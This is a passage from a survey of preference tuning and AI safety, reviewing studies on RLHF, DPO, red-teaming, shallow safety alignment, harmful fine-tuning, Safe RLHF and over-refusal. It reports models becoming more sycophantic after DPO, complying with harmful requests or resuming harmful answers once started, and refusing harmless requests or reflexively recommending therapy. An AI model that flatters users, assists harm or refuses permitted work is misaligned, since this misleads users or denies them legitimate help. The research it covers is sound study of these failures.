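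The difference between a good answer and a bad one was therefore still useful when the good answer alone was not. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the model had already seen better reasoning during SFT, so imitating Qwen3 made it worse. The same principle explains a failure in their data for Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without a long chain of reasoning. They had updated an older method, in which a GPT model ranks answers from several models, by using a newer judge and stronger models. The new data was no better than the old, probably because nearly all the answers were now good. Deliberately including poor answers, and always using the worst as the rejected answer, raised the average from 55.4 to 57.4. Adding pairs from the large and small Qwen models raised it to 60.4.

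The final 32-billion-parameter Instruct model went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning, mostly on verifiable rewards but also on scores from an AI judge. The team published its results after each stage:

| Test | SFT | DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation (AlpacaEval, length-controlled) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
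| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| Precise instructions (IFBench) | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |

DPO improved every score in the table and raised the conversation score by far the most. Reinforcement learning then reversed part of that gain but added most of the improvement in competition mathematics. In the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, DPO raised the conversation score from 69.1 to 78.6, but after a long run of reinforcement learning it was back to 69.1. The same run roughly doubled the model's score on following precise instructions.

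Preference tuning with DPO and reinforcement learning seem to complement each other, even though they improve many of the same abilities. Ettinger and colleagues tested the combination on the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. On the same ten benchmarks, it averaged 71.9 when reinforcement learning followed SFT directly, 74.1 when DPO came in between, and 72.7 with DPO but no reinforcement learning. The team ran each version only once, so the exact differences are uncertain.

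Length was still a problem in 2025. The larger Qwen model wrote longer answers than the smaller one, and the GPT judge favored long answers, so training on the data encouraged verbosity as well as quality. For the conversational part of the Instruct data, the team kept only pairs whose answers differed by at most 100 tokens. This filter lowered math scores after DPO, but the developers almost always preferred the shorter answers when they tried the models. The concise model also improved more steadily during reinforcement learning and finished with better scores.

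These results are good evidence for learning from contrasts between answers, but little evidence about the value of human judgment, because people did not label the new pairs. In some pairs, the larger model's answer automatically counted as better, and in others GPT-4.1 chose. The benchmarks would also miss some changes that the pairs caused. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that during the DPO stage, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 more than doubled its rate of sycophantic agreement, in which a model goes along with a user even when the user is wrong. The increase persisted through reinforcement learning. Training only on pairs from the large and small Qwen models produced more of this behaviour than training only on pairs judged by GPT.

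## How much safer did models become?

InstructGPT was only slightly safer than GPT-3, and only when instructed to be respectful. Ouyang and colleagues tested both models on RealToxicityPrompts, a public set of text openings for models to continue. An automatic classifier scored the toxicity of each continuation, and labellers rated continuations of 1,729 of the prompts. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when both were instructed to be respectful, but the two were about equally toxic without that instruction. When both were instructed to produce toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

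InstructGPT was also no less biased than GPT-3 on tests that used pairs of sentences differing in a detail such as gender. An unbiased model should assign both sentences the same probability. When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT scored worse because the two probabilities moved further apart, whether or not the more likely sentence was the stereotyped one.

Ouyang and colleagues write that perhaps InstructGPT's greatest limitation is that it usually does what the user asks, even when that could cause harm. This is probably because labellers put helpfulness first during training, so a helpful answer to a harmful request could win a comparison.

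They had also tried to measure harm directly and given up. At first, labellers judged whether each output was "potentially harmful", but this meant guessing how a customer would use it. Toxic text is harmful in a chatbot but useful for training a toxicity filter. Labellers then switched to narrower questions, such as whether an output contained violence or denigrated a protected group. Too few responses to customers' prompts did so to reveal a difference between models.

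Toxicity scores are easy to compute and repeat, but they measure offensive language rather than harm in general. A polite, accurate guide to committing a crime would score well, and so would a model that says very little. In human ratings, the SFT version was the least toxic of OpenAI's models, but labellers also liked it least. The researchers suspect that it wrote very short or degenerate continuations.

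### What changed when people labelled harm

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* offers the clearest evidence that comparisons can make a model safer. Anthropic's team trained some models only on helpfulness comparisons and others on comparisons from red-teaming as well. Crowdworkers found the helpful-only models far easier to provoke into harmful answers. The models trained on both kinds of data were much less harmful and still very helpful. Both groups had the same kind of training, so most of the difference probably comes from the labels about harm.

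Results from the reward models show why those labels were necessary. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than the 50% expected by chance at predicting which of two answers people considered less harmful. It tended to score the more harmful answer higher, presumably because that answer was more obliging. Training for helpfulness alone can therefore push a model towards assisting with harmful requests, which fits what happened with InstructGPT.

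Labels about harm had less effect on bias. After RLHF, Anthropic's models wrote more positively about every racial and religious group tested, but their gender biases closely tracked those of the underlying language models.

### How hard are the models to break?

Red-teaming measures something that a fixed list of prompts cannot, because a person can change approach when the model refuses. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, collected 38,961 attempts by 324 crowdworkers to get harmful answers from Anthropic's models. The models came in three sizes, from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters, and four types:

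- a plain language model, shown one example conversation
- a model with Anthropic's longer assistant prompt
- a model with rejection sampling, where a reward model picked the least harmful of 16 answers
- a model trained with RLHF

The crowdworkers did not know which type of model they were talking to. They rated their own success after each conversation, and a reward model separately scored the most harmful answer.

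The study's best-known finding is that, by the reward model's scores, RLHF models become harder to red-team as they grow, while the other types do not. The RLHF models were trained to maximise those same scores, so they were bound to do well on them. The crowdworkers' own ratings show no clear trend with size for any type of model.

The two measures agree on other points. Rejection sampling gave strong protection at every size, though the researchers thought it often worked by making the model evasive. The assistant prompt gave almost no protection, which surprised them because the same prompt had reduced toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts. They suggest that the benchmark's fixed prompts are less adversarial than a person in conversation. If so, toxicity benchmarks can overstate how well a safety method works.

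Red-team success is also subjective. When three reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations, agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. A low success rate also partly reflects who was attacking. About 50 people made 80% of the attempts, few of them had known expertise in subjects such as chemistry, and Anthropic's own staff found successful approaches that the crowdworkers missed.

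### Rules instead of a general idea of harm

DeepMind tried to make the judgments less subjective. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote 23 rules for *Sparrow*, a 70-billion-parameter assistant that could search the web. The rules included not making threats and not offering financial advice. In each test conversation, a participant tried to make the model break a particular rule and then judged whether it had.

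Sparrow broke the rule in 8% of these conversations, less often than the same base model did with only a prompt. Researchers trained reward models for helpfulness on human comparisons between answers, and trained a separate model to predict violations using people's yes-or-no judgments about the rules. They used both types of model in reinforcement learning. The finished system also generated eight candidate answers and chose the best.

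Specific rules made harm easier to judge. Raters agreed more on whether a conversation broke any specific rule about harm (0.53, on a scale similar to the one above) than on whether it was harmful in general (0.37). People who targeted one rule were also better at finding violations of it. But a list of rules leaves gaps. Of 566 conversations in which people looked for harm of any kind, at least 19 contained harms that no specific rule covered.

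The 8% figure is an average, and training did not help with the rules against stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, medical advice and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues had collected less data on these rules, to protect the raters' wellbeing, and web searches often returned convincing support for medical claims or even stereotypes. They also suspect that the helpfulness comparisons conflicted with the rule data. Many of the people who made those comparisons had never worked on the rules, so they may have unknowingly chosen answers that broke them.

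### Llama 2 and the amount of safety data

Meta gave safety its own stage in training Llama 2. Annotators first wrote a few thousand safe answers to adversarial prompts for the model to imitate. The model was soon writing more detailed safe answers than the average annotator, so the team switched to having annotators choose the safer of two answers, and trained a separate safety reward model on those choices. When asked for an email to scam someone out of $10,000, an early version trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) wrote one in the voice of a stranded robbery victim, while the final version refused and explained why.

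Meta had three people rate each answer to about 2,000 adversarial prompts on a five-point safety scale, and counted an answer as a violation if the majority gave it one of the two lowest ratings. Llama 2's chat models had violation rates similar to or lower than those of ChatGPT and the leading open chat models. They did worse in longer conversations than in single exchanges, and worst on unqualified advice, sometimes because they left out a disclaimer.

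Human raters can catch dangerous advice that a toxicity classifier would miss, and Meta's raters agreed closely with one another. But their ratings measure compliance with Meta's own guidelines on prompts that Meta chose. The ratings can also make an unhelpful model look good. Falcon, an open competitor, had few violations in single exchanges largely because it answered in a sentence or two.

On ToxiGen, a test of hateful language, the share of toxic outputs also fell, from 24.6% for the 70-billion-parameter base model to 0.01% for its chat version. In repeated red-teaming of the 7-billion-parameter model, the number of prompts that produced a violation fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour. Both results reflect all of the safety training, so they don't show how much the comparisons contributed.

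In a separate experiment, Meta trained six models on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, adding between none and all of about 100,000 safety examples. As the amount of safety data increased, the average safety score improved substantially and the worst answers gradually disappeared, while the average helpfulness score stayed about the same. This is good evidence that more safety data makes a model safer, because little else differed between the models. However, Meta scored the answers with its own reward models, and the models trained on more safety data also refused more harmless requests.

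### GPT-4's refusals

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. It also followed OpenAI's policies on sensitive requests, such as those about medical advice or self-harm, 29% more often. On RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

These figures, including the 82% reduction, reflect several changes at once, so they do not show what preference tuning alone adds. GPT-3.5 had also been through RLHF, GPT-4 had a different base model, and GPT-4's safety training went well beyond human comparisons. OpenAI found that a model could still give advice on committing crimes after RLHF, and thought vague instructions to labellers could be one cause. It therefore added rule-based rewards, for which GPT-4 itself graded answers against written criteria,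 such as whether a refusal was in the desired style. More than 50 outside experts also tested the model, and the team used their findings to collect more training data.

*DecodingTrust* (2023) separately tested GPT-4 on RealToxicityPrompts and found results similar to those for InstructGPT. Under ordinary instructions, GPT-4 had a 0.3% chance of producing toxic text from non-toxic openings and a 31% chance from toxic ones, compared with 26% and 100% for Curie, a version of GPT-3 without preference tuning. Under instructions designed to bring out bad behaviour, GPT-4's chance of producing toxic text was 100% for both kinds of opening, and its most toxic outputs were rated more toxic than GPT-3.5's. Preference tuning and the other safety measures had greatly improved GPT-4's default behaviour, but someone who controlled its instructions could still override them.

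### Does safety training go beyond the first few words?

A model that refuses nearly every harmful request in a test may have learned little more than how to begin a refusal. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) studied small chat models from Meta and Google, which had been through both SFT and preference tuning. Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

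The researchers then took the base model, which had no safety training, and made its answers begin with a refusal phrase. Its rate of harmful answers dropped from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The base model had already learned from the web that text that starts with a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its measured effect by changing only how answers begin.

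It seems to do roughly that. Qi and colleagues compared the chat and base models' predictions at each point in a harmful answer. The KL divergence between them was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. The probability of a harmful answer *h* to a request *x* shows why this can look like success:

P(h | x) = P(first token | x) × P(rest | x, first token)

The probability of a harmful answer is the probability that the model starts one multiplied by the probability that it then finishes it. Training can bring the product close to zero by lowering only the first factor, which leaves the model likely to finish a harmful answer once it has begun. When the researchers tested the chat models on answers that already had a harmful opening, the rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to more than 50%. They argue that this weakness explains why several unrelated ways of getting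 round safety training all work.

Ordinary training does little to teach a model anything deeper than refusing from the first word. Human-written example answers do not start by helping with a crime and then switch to refusing. In RLHF, the reward model scores only what the policy writes, and a policy that has learned to refuse immediately rarely writes the middle of a harmful answer, so it gets almost no penalty for what it would have written there. Here too, the data covers only some of the model's possible answers, and fresh on-policy data does not solve the problem.

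### Are harmful abilities removed or bypassed?

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause of toxic output inside GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. They trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic text from the model's internal activity, then used it to find 128 vectors, sets of numbers within the model's parameters, that make toxic words more likely when active. Subtracting one of these vectors during generation cut the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, which suggests that the vectors contribute to toxic output.

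The team then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. The toxicity score fell to 0.208, and the model's general ability to predict text got only slightly worse. Yet the model's parameters, including the toxic vectors, had hardly changed, with every set pointing in almost exactly the same direction as before. Many tiny changes had together shifted the model's internal activity away from the patterns that switch the toxic vectors on. Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO had bypassed the ability to write toxic text without removing it, and they restored the toxic behaviour with a simple intervention.

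The experiment demonstrates well how preference tuning can work, but it is weak evidence about how it works in large assistants. GPT-2 medium is tiny by current standards, and the prompts mostly drew out swearing and insults rather than dangerous knowledge. The preference pairs came from a program rather than human judgments. Still, the conclusion fits Qi and colleagues' finding that a safety-trained model can continue a harmful answer once it has started.

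It also fits how easily further training can undo safety. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2's chat model on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates. The largest changes were again in the first few tokens. Even training on harmless data did some damage. After the model was trained to summarise conversations, 23.4% of its answers to harmful requests were harmful.

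### Making safety go deeper

Qi and colleagues tested two remedies. For the first, they trained the chat model on 256 artificial examples, many of which begin with part of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests so that the model would stay useful. These are the harmful answers as a share of all answers, before and after:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
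| Answer has already gone wrong for 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Answer has already gone wrong for 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automatically optimised attack | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated sampling with varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. Safety improved most on tests that closely resemble the new training examples, while the optimised attack's success rate fell by only about half. The model also remained vulnerable to further training on harmful data.

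The second remedy addresses that weakness by limiting how much further training can change the first five tokens of an answer. With this limit, training on the 100 harmful examples left 4.6% of answers harmful, compared with 88.9% for ordinary fine-tuning in the same experiment. After training on conversation summaries, 3.2% of answers were harmful, and the summaries were almost as good as without the limit. The limit protects a model only when its developer controls the fine-tuning, as when a company lets customers adapt its model, so it cannot protect a model that anyone can download and train as they like.

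Neither remedy uses preference pairs, but *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suggests that training on pairs can also produce deeper changes. It compares standard DPO with a version that trains in stages. Across three models, the staged version suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers about three times as strongly in total. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of shallow training has usually faded, average suppression was 9.0 with staged training and 3.3 with standard DPO. The staged models were also safer when an answer had already started badly. The suppression figures come from 200 answers similar to those in the training data, so they are weaker evidence about unfamiliar requests.

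*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) instead uses what safety-trained models have already learned. It finds that a model's internal activity differs between harmful and harmless answers, and that the difference becomes clearer as the answer gets longer. This signal is weak when measured on the words of the answer itself, but strong when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. A model can therefore keep writing an answer even when its internal activity clearly indicates that the answer is harmful. A developer could use the signal to stop the answer partway through, without any new preference data.

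### How much credit do preference data deserve?

The recent studies suggest that a model can be safe by default but less safe under pressure. Like the comparison of KTO and DPO on prompts about violence, they also show that results depend heavily on the training method. Preference tuning can make a model slightly less safe when the preference data is mainly about other things, as happened with the largest Tülu 3 model.

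Anthropic's comparison of helpful-only models with helpful-and-harmless ones is the strongest evidence that human preference data made models much safer. Most later results reflect other safety methods as well as preference data. Meta trained Llama 2 on safe demonstrations before using any safety comparisons. It also had the model answer adversarial prompts with an added instruction to be safe and responsible, then trained it to give the same answers without the instruction. Sparrow's training also relied on judgments about whether it followed rules, and GPT-4's on rule-based rewards.

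Some protection comes from monitoring requests rather than from training the assistant. In 2022, Anthropic built a detector that flags requests when the model's internal activity differs from its activity on ordinary requests for help. Given one harmful and one ordinary request, the detector ranked the harmful one as more unusual about 85% of the time, without having seen any examples of harmful requests. Ten examples raised this to 94%. In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI likewise advised developers to monitor for abuse after release, because people could still get around the model's training.

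## What did the gains cost?

Training a model to be harmless can make it less helpful, because a refusal is often the safest answer. Training on people's preferences can also weaken abilities that the comparisons don't cover, and it tends to make a model's answers more alike. Developers have found at least a partial remedy for each problem.

### Why one quality counts against the other

In Anthropic's 2022 data, reward models trained only on helpfulness tended to prefer the more harmful of two answers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports the opposite problem in reward models trained only on harmlessness, which did much worse than chance at picking the more helpful answer. In red-teaming conversations the obliging answer is usually the harmful one, so a reward model trained only on these conversations can learn to give obliging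 answers low scores.

Most goals don't clash like this. When Anthropic's team added OpenAI's comparisons of summaries to its own data, large reward models scored both summaries and conversations as accurately as models trained on only one of the two.

Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons also works, but better for large models. The team kept the total at 42,000 comparisons and varied the mixture in steps of 10%. Larger reward models were more accurate on both qualities and depended less on the exact proportions. In a related test, giving harmlessness ten times as much weight reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% for one with 52 billion. The researchers suggest that a reward model first has to recognise the kind of request and then apply the right standard, and that larger models are better at the first step.

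### Why the assistant kept recommending therapy

A good reward model did not guarantee a sensible assistant. Earlier in the project, many of the assistants Anthropic trained gave the same exaggerated answer to every remotely sensitive question. They recommended therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

The team concluded that training had gone too far on harmlessness and not far enough on helpfulness. The policy's harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were still ordinary. Harmlessness scores were easier to raise because the policy only had to recognise a suspicious request and write something like "I can't answer that".

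The team's data collection made this worse because red-teaming conversations always continued from the more harmful answer. After the first exchange, the comparisons therefore contained almost no good replies to bad requests. A model could learn from them what to avoid, but not how to explain why a request was harmful or talk someone out of it, which the researchers call acting as a "hostage negotiator".

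Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning partly solved the problem. The researchers also recommend asking crowdworkers to choose the best reply instead of the worst. Workers would need clear instructions for this, because some in early trials got confused when they had to provoke harmful replies and reward harmless ones at the same time.

Models can also be too cautious about harmless questions. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their instructions encouraged labellers to reward humility, and that the reward model therefore learned to favour hedging.

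### Two labels for the same answer

Anthropic collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, so each comparison was judged on only one of the two. In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected both judgments on the same answers. Their crowdworkers, more than 70 in all, first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation and animal abuse, and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for each quality. Detailed instructions for making methamphetamine could rank first for helpfulness and last for harmlessness.

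Workers judged each question and answer together, so a responsible reply to a harmful question counted as safe. The dataset could therefore include the kind of example that Anthropic's lacked. It has 361,903 comparisons for helpfulness and the same number for harmlessness. Workers agreed 82% of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only 62% of the time on helpfulness rankings and 61% on harmlessness rankings.

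Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, used labels of this kind to train two models. A reward model *R* scores helpfulness, and a cost model *C* scores harm. Unlike an ordinary reward model, the cost model also learns from the safe and unsafe labels, so its scores have a fixed zero point. Answers above zero count as harmful and answers below zero as safe. The policy then has a goal and a limit:

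maximise the average of R(x, y), subject to: average of C(x, y) + d ≤ 0

The setting *d* controls how strict the limit is. During training, the policy maximises R − λC, where λ is the weight on the harm score C. The algorithm raises λ while the average harm score is over the limit and lowers it once the policy is within the limit.

Suppose a detailed answer to a harmful request has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, while a refusal has a reward of −1 and a cost of −2. Each response's score is its reward minus λ times its cost. If λ is 0.5, the detailed answer scores 1.5 and the refusal scores 0. If λ is 2, the detailed answer scores 0 and the refusal scores 3. When harmful answers become rare, λ can fall again, which reduces the incentive to refuse everything.

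Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of this training on Alpaca-7B, a small open assistant, adding new red-teaming prompts in the second and third. On their test prompts, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. The final model also gained 364 Elo points in human comparisons of helpfulness, which implies that people would find its answer more helpful than the original model's about 89% of the time.

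Two comparisons support the design. Workers agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when they judged these separately, but 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. Training on the single preference made the model much more helpful but improved harmlessness far less. The team also tried seven fixed values of λ between 0.01 and 100. Extreme values improved one quality but worsened the other, and GPT-4 rated the answers from even moderate values below those from the adjustable weight. All of this evidence comes from single exchanges with one 7-billion-parameter model.

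The limit also applies only to the average cost. If *d* is zero, one very safe answer with a cost of −3 can offset a harmful one with a cost of 1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to meet the limit, and adds a statistical method that provides one.

Other researchers have kept the two labels but changed the data or the method. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) found that using both labels made Alpaca models significantly safer, and that its data produced more helpful and more harmless models than BeaverTails. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), the SafeDPO method optimizes for the same constrained goal without reinforcement learning. That paper's own method balances reward against cost while the model generates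 text, without changing the model itself.

### How common is over-refusal?

A model that rarely gives harmful answers may also refuse many harmless requests, so researchers test for both. XSTest, which Röttger, Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, combines harmful requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program).

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, used the test on 54 small reward models that they had trained on Anthropic's data. The table gives the share of cases in which a reward model scored the right kind of answer higher:

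| Training data | Harmless request: should answer | Harmful request: should refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 91.4% | 11.5% |
| Harmlessness only | 5.8% | 98.7% |
| Both | 63.9% | 86.1% |

A policy trained on rewards from the harmlessness-only models would have learned to refuse almost every request on the test. Even the mixed models preferred a refusal for about a third of the harmless requests.

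Real assistants refuse ordinary requests much less often. When Touvron and colleagues varied the amount of safety data for Llama 2, the models wrongly refused at most 0.05% of ordinary requests. On a test set of harmless requests containing alarming words, wrongful refusals rose from 15% to 27% as the safety data increased. Over-refusal thus mainly affects harmless requests that look harmful, and it would barely show up in an average over everyday requests.

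Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the source of the conflict inside their reward models. They identified the neurons, or individual units of the network, that were most active on each kind of data. About half of these neurons were the same in the helpfulness-only and harmlessness-only models, compared with 30% expected by chance. Switching off these shared neurons in the mixed models reduced accuracy by 10 points on safety tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests. Switching off neurons linked to only one goal reduced accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

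The researchers then copied the shared neurons' activity from each single-goal model into the mixed one. On safety tests, the two copies usually pushed the results in opposite directions, which suggests that the goals compete for the same neurons. On helpfulness tests, the effect was close to zero. The experiment may overstate the problem for a large assistant. It used small models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, and Anthropic found that the conflict lessens as models get larger.

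### Is there a ceiling?

In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the conflict comes from the prompts. They trained a Llama 3 model with DPO and measured how often it responded safely to harmful requests and how often its answers to ordinary requests won a comparison. For the last two rows, they selected the preference pairs from either 16 or 64 sampled answers to each prompt.

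| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| DPO on safety data | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| DPO on helpfulness data | 30.0% | 68.3% |
| DPO on both, 16 answers per prompt | 99.5% | 54.4% |
| DPO on both, 64 answers per prompt | 99.4% | 54.3% |

Training on both helpfulness and safety data made the model very safe but far less helpful than training on helpfulness data alone. Sampling more answers didn't help, because a plainly harmful request leaves little room for an answer that is both safe and useful. Over 30% of the model's answers to these requests got the lowest possible helpfulness score.

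Huang and colleagues therefore had a language model merge prompts with different aims. In an invented example, someone asks how to pick a neighbour's lock and which lock to buy for their own door. A good reply declines the first request and answers the second, so refusing both is no longer the best answer. The model being trained answered each merged prompt several times, and the team paired its most helpful safe answer with its least helpful unsafe one.

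The team replaced the pure safety data with 5,856 of these examples. In a test with a different helpfulness dataset, the resulting model gave safe answers 96.5% of the time and had a win rate of 79.1%. The best rival methods were about as safe, but their win rates were only around 70%. The ceiling seems to depend heavily on the training data. But the safety test contained only harmful requests, so a model could do well on it and still refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

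### Abilities that nobody was judging

Labellers for InstructGPT compared answers to customers' requests, and most of those requests were unlike standard tests of language ability. Reinforcement learning made the model worse than GPT-3 on several of these tests. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax" and worry that a large drop in performance would encourage people to use more capable but less aligned models.

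These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included a few worked examples:

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT model | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reasoning about a passage (DROP) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Choosing a plausible ending (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| Translating French into English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

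The last column is the released version of InstructGPT. To recover the lost abilities, the team mixed ordinary next-token prediction into reinforcement learning, so the policy maximised:

average of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ] + γ × average of log π(pretraining text)

The first part is the usual reward with its KL penalty. The second rewards the policy for still assigning high probability to text from GPT-3's original training data. The team set γ to 27.8 and used eight pretraining examples for every answer the policy wrote, which doubled the training time.

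When the team instead raised the KL penalty coefficient, β, to 100 times its usual value on the smallest model, the performance losses on SQuAD and DROP remained and the reward fell sharply. A likely reason is that the penalty applies only to the policy's answers to customers' prompts, so it does little to protect abilities that those prompts rarely require.

Mixing pretraining text into the training did not recover all the lost performance. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP and InstructGPT only 15.2. The SFT model scored 15.8, so imitating demonstrations may have caused much of that loss before any training on comparisons. Adding pretraining text also seems to have made the model somewhat less truthful. In one format of TruthfulQA, 75% of answers were truthful and informative without the added text and 69% with it, both far above GPT-3's 25%. The added text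 hardly changed labellers' overall preferences.

### Why Anthropic found a bonus instead

Anthropic's team, which did not mix in any pretraining text, reported almost the opposite result. Averaged over seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and language, RLHF made small models worse but improved the 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models when the prompt contained no examples. With examples, the large models did about as well as before.

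Model size cannot fully explain the difference. Before OpenAI added pretraining text, its 175-billion-parameter model lost about 18 points on SQuAD, while the 6-billion-parameter one lost 10. Anthropic's small models may also have suffered because nearly all the comparisons used answers from 52-billion-parameter models, a caveat the researchers mention.

The choice of tests probably matters more. OpenAI's largest losses were on tests where the model has to write a precise answer or translation. Most of Anthropic's tests asked the model to choose between given options, and the one test on which its large models did not improve, TriviaQA, requires a written answer. InstructGPT's results also fit this pattern, since RLHF raised its score from 56% to 70%, even without pretraining text, on a yes-or-no test of whether one statement follows from another. Neither team tested this explanation directly.

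Another difference is that OpenAI first trained its models to imitate demonstrations, while Anthropic did not. On HellaSwag, the only one of the four tests in the table that both teams used, OpenAI's SFT model, which was trained on demonstrations but not comparisons, scored lower than its RLHF model. Learning from comparisons was therefore probably not the main cause of that loss.

Anthropic's large programming models became modestly better at solving Python problems after RLHF on conversations containing almost no code, but giving the original model a good prompt worked slightly better. Some of the improvement may therefore come from understanding what the test requires. The effect of preference tuning on capabilities has also varied among later models. DPO lowered the largest Tülu 3 model's score on competition mathematics but raised that of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model.

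### Less variety and poorer calibration

The RLHF objective can remove variety even when the labels are perfect. In the candle wax example, 27% of labellers prefer the long answer. But if the starting model writes both answers equally often and β is 0.1, the best policy almost never writes the long one. Its answers would match the split among labellers only if β were 1, and developers have generally used much smaller values.

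*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared SFT with RLHF on summarising and following instructions. The RLHF models generalised better to prompts unlike those in training, especially when the difference was large, but their answers to the same prompt varied much less. The templated news summaries that Karouzos and colleagues found are a more recent example of this loss of variety.

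Narrower output can also make a model harder to study. After RLHF, Anthropic's models were less than a tenth as likely to complete a sentence such as "The CEO was a" with a gendered word. Measuring gender bias from so few completions would have produced mostly noise, so the team had to design another test.

Less variety does not always reduce performance. Anthropic's researchers worried that an RLHF model would benefit less from retrying a programming problem because its attempts would be too similar. They gave the original and RLHF versions of a 52-billion-parameter model up to 100 attempts and chose the best sampling settings for each. The RLHF model solved more problems than the original at every number of attempts.

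Calibration worsens for a related reason. A model that strongly favours one answer will look more confident than it should. OpenAI's GPT-4 report compares the model's confidence with its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The average gap between the two was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 afterwards. The comparison covers all of GPT-4's post-training, so it does not isolate the effect of human preferences.

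Much of the lost calibration may be easy to restore. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues found that an RLHF model at Anthropic seemed badly calibrated. Raising its temperature, which spreads probability more evenly across the options, largely corrected this. The model had apparently kept useful information about its uncertainty.

A higher temperature also makes written answers more varied, but it can make them less coherent. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the preference pairs. The method samples many answers to a prompt, marks an unusual but good one as chosen and a common but poor one as rejected, and trains as in ordinary DPO. The resulting models wrote stories and character descriptions that were more varied and of similar quality. But the developer has to decide how to measure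 variety, and a model can learn to use rarer words without expressing more varied ideas.

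## Why did preference tuning become the default?

Preference tuning went from one company's product to standard practice in about two years. In January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for customers of its API, which lets other companies' software use its models. Anthropic described its own preference-tuned assistant that April, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November. By 2024, Google, Meta and Alibaba were training models on comparisons too.

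### Who adopted it

Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, searched the public documentation of six model families from five companies for answers to ten questions, such as who the labellers were and how many comparisons they made. All six teams had collected human comparisons, though they used them in different ways:

| Models | Report | What people did | How training used it |
|---|---|---|---|
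| InstructGPT (OpenAI) | 2022 | Ranked 4 to 9 answers | Reward model, PPO |
| Forerunner of Claude (Anthropic) | 2022 | Chose between two answers | Reward model, PPO |
| Llama 2 (Meta) | 2023 | Chose between two answers | Reward model, rejection sampling, PPO |
| Gemini (Google) | 2023 | Gave relative preferences | Reward model, reinforcement learning |
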